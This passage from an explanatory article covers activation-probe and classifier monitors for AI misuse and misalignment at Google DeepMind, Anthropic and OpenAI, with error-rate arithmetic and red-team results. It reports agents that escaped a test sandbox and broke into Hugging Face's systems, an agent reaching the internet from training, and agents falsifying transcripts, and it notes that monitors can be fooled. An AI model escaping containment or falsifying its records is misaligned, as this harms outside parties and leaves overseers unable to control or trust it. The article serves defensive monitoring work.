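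5. **Change one part of the input at a time.** Remove the suspicious instruction, reverse the rule, or keep the meaning and alter the tone. The compliance probe failed this kind of test, and some detectors of quirky models may have been responding to names in much the same way.
6. **Try simpler explanations of the score.** See whether word counts, sentiment or a random direction separates the same cases. If a direction taken from film reviews does nearly as well as the probe, the alarm is poor evidence of anything more specific than tone.
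7. **Intervene on the suspected cause.** Predict a particular change in behaviour that the model is capable of, and include a random direction of equal strength. If nothing happens, try other layers and strengths before rejecting the explanation, because the trivia experiment shows how little a single failed method can settle.
8. **Choose a response that doesn't rely on steering.** The operator can withhold the answer, look up the disputed fact or ask a person to review the conversation. If the cause is still unknown, keep the case out of the trusted set, or the monitor may learn to treat the next one as normal.

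## Monitors in deployed systems

An investigator can follow a procedure like that for a few alarms a day. A commercial assistant may handle millions of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, so the workload depends mostly on how often the monitor flags harmless requests.

### False alarms when real cases are rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 is a real case of misuse and a monitor has a false-positive rate of 15%, close to that of layerwise fingerprinting in its backdoor tests. The monitor would raise about 1,500 false alarms. Even if it also caught the real case, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct, and a reviewer spending five minutes on each alarm could take up to 125 hours to find it.

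In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of requests are real cases, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{share caught}}{\pi \times \text{share caught} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

If one case in 10,000 is real, a monitor that catches every real one must have a false-positive rate of about 0.01% or lower for at least half its alarms to be correct.

Few monitors are that good, so developers use one that needs little compute to choose which requests a more compute-intensive one will check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that gives an idea of what a second check can do. A short instruction, added after each of Claude's responses, has the model assess the safety of the conversation. The model produces a written verdict, so the tool isn't an activation monitor. At a false-positive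 rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

A check with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 100 false alarms if it examined all 10,000 requests. If it examined only the 1,500 requests flagged by the first monitor, and the two made independent mistakes, it would raise about 15. But if the first monitor also flagged every harmless request that the check flags, all 100 false alarms would remain. Combining the two therefore reduces false alarms only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

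Staging also saves computation. If the first check uses 1 unit per request and the second uses 1,000, running them in sequence uses an average of about 151 units per request, because only 15% of requests reach the second. But both monitors must flag a real case for the pair to catch it. If the first catches 90% of real cases and the second catches 78% of those, the pair catches about 70%. The first monitor should therefore have a low threshold, since a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computation.

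### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, only while it processes the user's input. These requests are hard to detect because a request to exploit a software flaw can look much like a request to find and fix one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

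Probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones. The researchers tested them by surrounding harmless and harmful requests with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks, because averaging dilutes high scores on a few tokens. If 100 tokens of a million-token prompt score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.001. An attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

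Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but brings back the multiple-comparisons problem. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score by chance, about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 63% of million-token prompts will contain such a token. One probe that used maximum scores caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

The design that the researchers selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

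$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. With equal weights, a single token scoring 10 among zeros gives a result of 1, while ten consecutive tokens scoring 10 give a result of 10, however long the rest of the prompt is.

The table compares this probe with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same prompts and gave a verdict in words.

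| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
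| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as part of a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe had been trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically searches for better programs, found another design that needed only short prompts for training. This design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of ordinary long prompts.

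Kramár and colleagues also combined the errors into one figure that weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighted error was 2.6% for the selected probe, 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both Flash and Pro have a lower error than any probe in their results, although they write that another of their probes outperformed all the language models. The probes' advantage is that they cost over 10,000 times less than a language model.

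Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The combined system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the other prompts to Flash. When Flash handled 8% of prompts, the combined system had a lower error than Flash alone. Another setting also beat Flash with about a fiftieth of its computation, although the uncertainty ranges of most of these results overlap.

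The findings informed probes that Google DeepMind has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini to limit misuse for cyberattacks. But the error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how well the deployed probes work. If one in 10,000 ordinary short prompts were an attack, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean about 70 false alarms for each real attack, which is another reason to have a second stage.

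### Anthropic's classifier probes

Anthropic's safety classifiers are meant to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version in which separate language models checked the user's input and the assistant's output. These classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the assistant by 23.7%.

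*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs a linear probe before a language-model classifier. The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and covers both the user's message and the response. It scores the response token by token as the model writes, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

The researchers had to train a token-by-token probe with labels that applied only to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often has a harmless beginning, and ordinary training would push the probe to be suspicious of that too. They first averaged the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, then gave each position $t$ a weight in training of

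$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. If three positions score −3, −3 and 4, the third gets 99.8% of the weight, so the harmless beginning hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule concentrates the penalty on whichever passage looks most suspicious, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier probe, built for Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful answers. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats, a probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers missed more. This result may not apply to Google DeepMind's single-layer probe, because the models, subjects and probe designs all differed. The all-layer probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language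 model, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe's scores also agreed less with those of the language-model classifiers than the classifiers' scores did with each other, which is useful in a staged system. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku-based classifier and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

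Anthropic ran this system on real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores requests without affecting what users see. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of 10,000 exchanges, about 550 would go to the second stage and 5 would raise a final alarm. If one of the 10,000 were a real attack and the system caught it, there would be four false alarms instead of 1,500.

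The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single language-model classifier that reads everything, and an eighth of the computation of a staged system without a probe. The probe itself requires almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small language model.

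Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. That is 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the staged system without a probe and 0.019 for the older design. A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain, so the gain in robustness is much less well established than the saving in computation. If the new system were only as robust as the staged one without a probe, attackers making 198,000 similar attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about half the time.

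### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

The Google DeepMind and Anthropic probes monitor for misuse by people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system for catching its own models acting without authorisation. The first layer, Layer 0, consists of activation probes. These are followed by a language model that reviews the monitored agent's work, an AI agent that investigates suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation before a person responds.

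According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes have low thresholds to miss as little as possible. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

Random checks like these let OpenAI estimate how many cases the first stage of monitoring misses, which it otherwise couldn't do because later stages normally receive only the cases the first stage flags. If the probes miss 100 cases, a 5% sample will contain about five of them. If the reviewer recognises those five, OpenAI can multiply by 20 to estimate the total. The estimate will be rough when misses are rare.

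OpenAI skips the probes for reinforcement learning of its most advanced models and for internal use of its coding agent, Codex, where activity goes straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, but it doesn't necessarily read their activations in all of them.

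OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026, when agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running during the test. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result.

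In September, the monitors caught another agent reaching the internet from a training run, this time within 15 minutes. If advanced training runs were already bypassing the probes by September, the later monitoring layers caught the agent without them. Neither case shows how much the activation probes contribute.

### What investigators examined after the July incident

The August investigation relied on what the agents had written. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the message board that the agents had used to coordinate. Henry, who builds activation probes, reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page account.

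A word search can show only that the reports don't discuss activations, and someone may still have examined them. But METR also wrote that it couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had told it the company's own researchers couldn't access the model either. That makes a later study of the model's activations unlikely.

METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, and it couldn't rule out having missed better attempts. An activation monitor running at the time would have provided evidence that didn't depend on what the agents wrote. That evidence wouldn't have been conclusive, because a model or an attacker can sometimes make activations look normal to a monitor.

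### Documented uses and proposals

| Developer | What the probes look for | Where they read | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Requests for help with cyberattacks | One middle layer, user's input | In user-facing versions of Gemini |
| Anthropic | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | All layers, input and response | A month of real traffic in shadow deployment |
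| OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour by its own models | Internal activations | First layer of its monitoring, with exceptions |

None of these accounts describes an unsupervised monitor in production, meaning one trained only on trusted examples to detect anything unusual across the whole network. Anthropic's probe comes closest because it reads every layer, but it was trained on labelled exchanges about a particular kind of harm. OpenAI's uncertainty about unfamiliar misalignment suggests that its probes were also trained to recognise known kinds.

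Most of the other methods have been research tools so far. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before its release, and Goodfire tested its reward-hacking monitors on benchmarks. Layerwise fingerprinting and activation capping have only been proposed for use in live systems.

Unsupervised monitors aren't ready to raise final alarms, partly because they flag too many harmless requests. A fingerprinting monitor that flags 15% of harmless requests would have to flag 300 times fewer to match the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's system. It is more plausible as a first stage, because 15% is only about three times the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe sends onward. But the second stage would be harder to design, because a classifier for weapons questions has a defined target, whereas a check on unusual activations has to determine what is unusual and then whether it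 matters.

### When users, context lengths or weights change

Any of these monitors can become less accurate without being faulty. The simplest reason is a change in who uses the service. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. If security questions make up 1% of a service's traffic and ordinary short prompts make up the rest, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.76%. If more security professionals start using the service and that share rises to 20%, the rate rises to 1.9%, even though the probe, threshold and model have not changed.

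The operator can raise the threshold for everyone, which will make the monitor miss more attacks, or retrain the probe on the new users' harmless questions. Retraining is usually better if the operator can get the labels. The second stage may need more capacity in the meantime.

Longer conversations cause a similar problem for any monitor that keeps its highest score, because each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. An operator can set different thresholds for different lengths, but should also check that the monitor still detects attacks in long inputs, because a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that it does. The averaging probe flagged only 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, but it also missed 99% of the attacks.

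Changing a model's weights affects an activation monitor more directly than a monitor that reads text. Anthropic's second-stage classifier can read a new model's responses straight away, though its error rates may change. The probe depends on directions in the guarded model's activations. After a light update, these directions may still work, but the operator has to test them. With a completely new model, the operator has to run the labelled texts through it, record the new activations and fit a new probe.

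Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes the same problem for monitors that review coding agents. When a developer swaps in a new model, the agent's behaviour changes at once, but the monitor still applies the old model's rules until someone updates them. A developer can avoid this gap by preparing the new monitor and running it in shadow deployment before release.

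Setting a new threshold requires many harmless examples when the target false-positive rate is low. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 examples should produce five false alarms, but the actual number could easily be two or nine by chance. With 200,000 examples, the expected number is 100, and the actual number will usually be within 20 of that. In a staged system, the operator also has to recheck the second stage, because a new probe will send it a different mix of cases.

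### What it costs to store activations

A probe can run without storing activations, because it can score each token as the model processes it and then discard the vector. Anthropic's probe smooths its scores with a running average, so it carries over only one number from one token to the next. Storage becomes expensive when an operator keeps activations to train new probes later or investigate an alarm.

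Llama-3-8B computes 131,072 residual-stream numbers per token. At two bytes each, they take up about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 262 megabytes for a 1,000-token conversation. A service with a million such conversations a day would produce 262 terabytes of activations a day, compared with about 4 gigabytes of text. Keeping only one layer would reduce the activations to about 8 terabytes a day, and keeping only one score per token would reduce them to about 2 gigabytes.

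Even one layer's activations are difficult to store when the input is long. For a million-token prompt, a layer with 4,096 numbers per token takes over 8 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues found that their long-prompt training data didn't fit in the memory of their accelerators, the specialised chips that run the training. They had to keep moving data in and out of that memory, which made training on long prompts resource-intensive.

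For most investigations, storing the text and recomputing the activations when needed makes more sense. Running the same tokens through the same weights gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. An operator could keep a score for every conversation, the full text where its privacy rules allow, and complete activations only for flagged cases and a small random sample. Recomputing requires the exact text and a working copy of the old model, including any temporary version used only for research. The July investigators had the transcripts, some of which the agents had altered, but they couldn't run the model.
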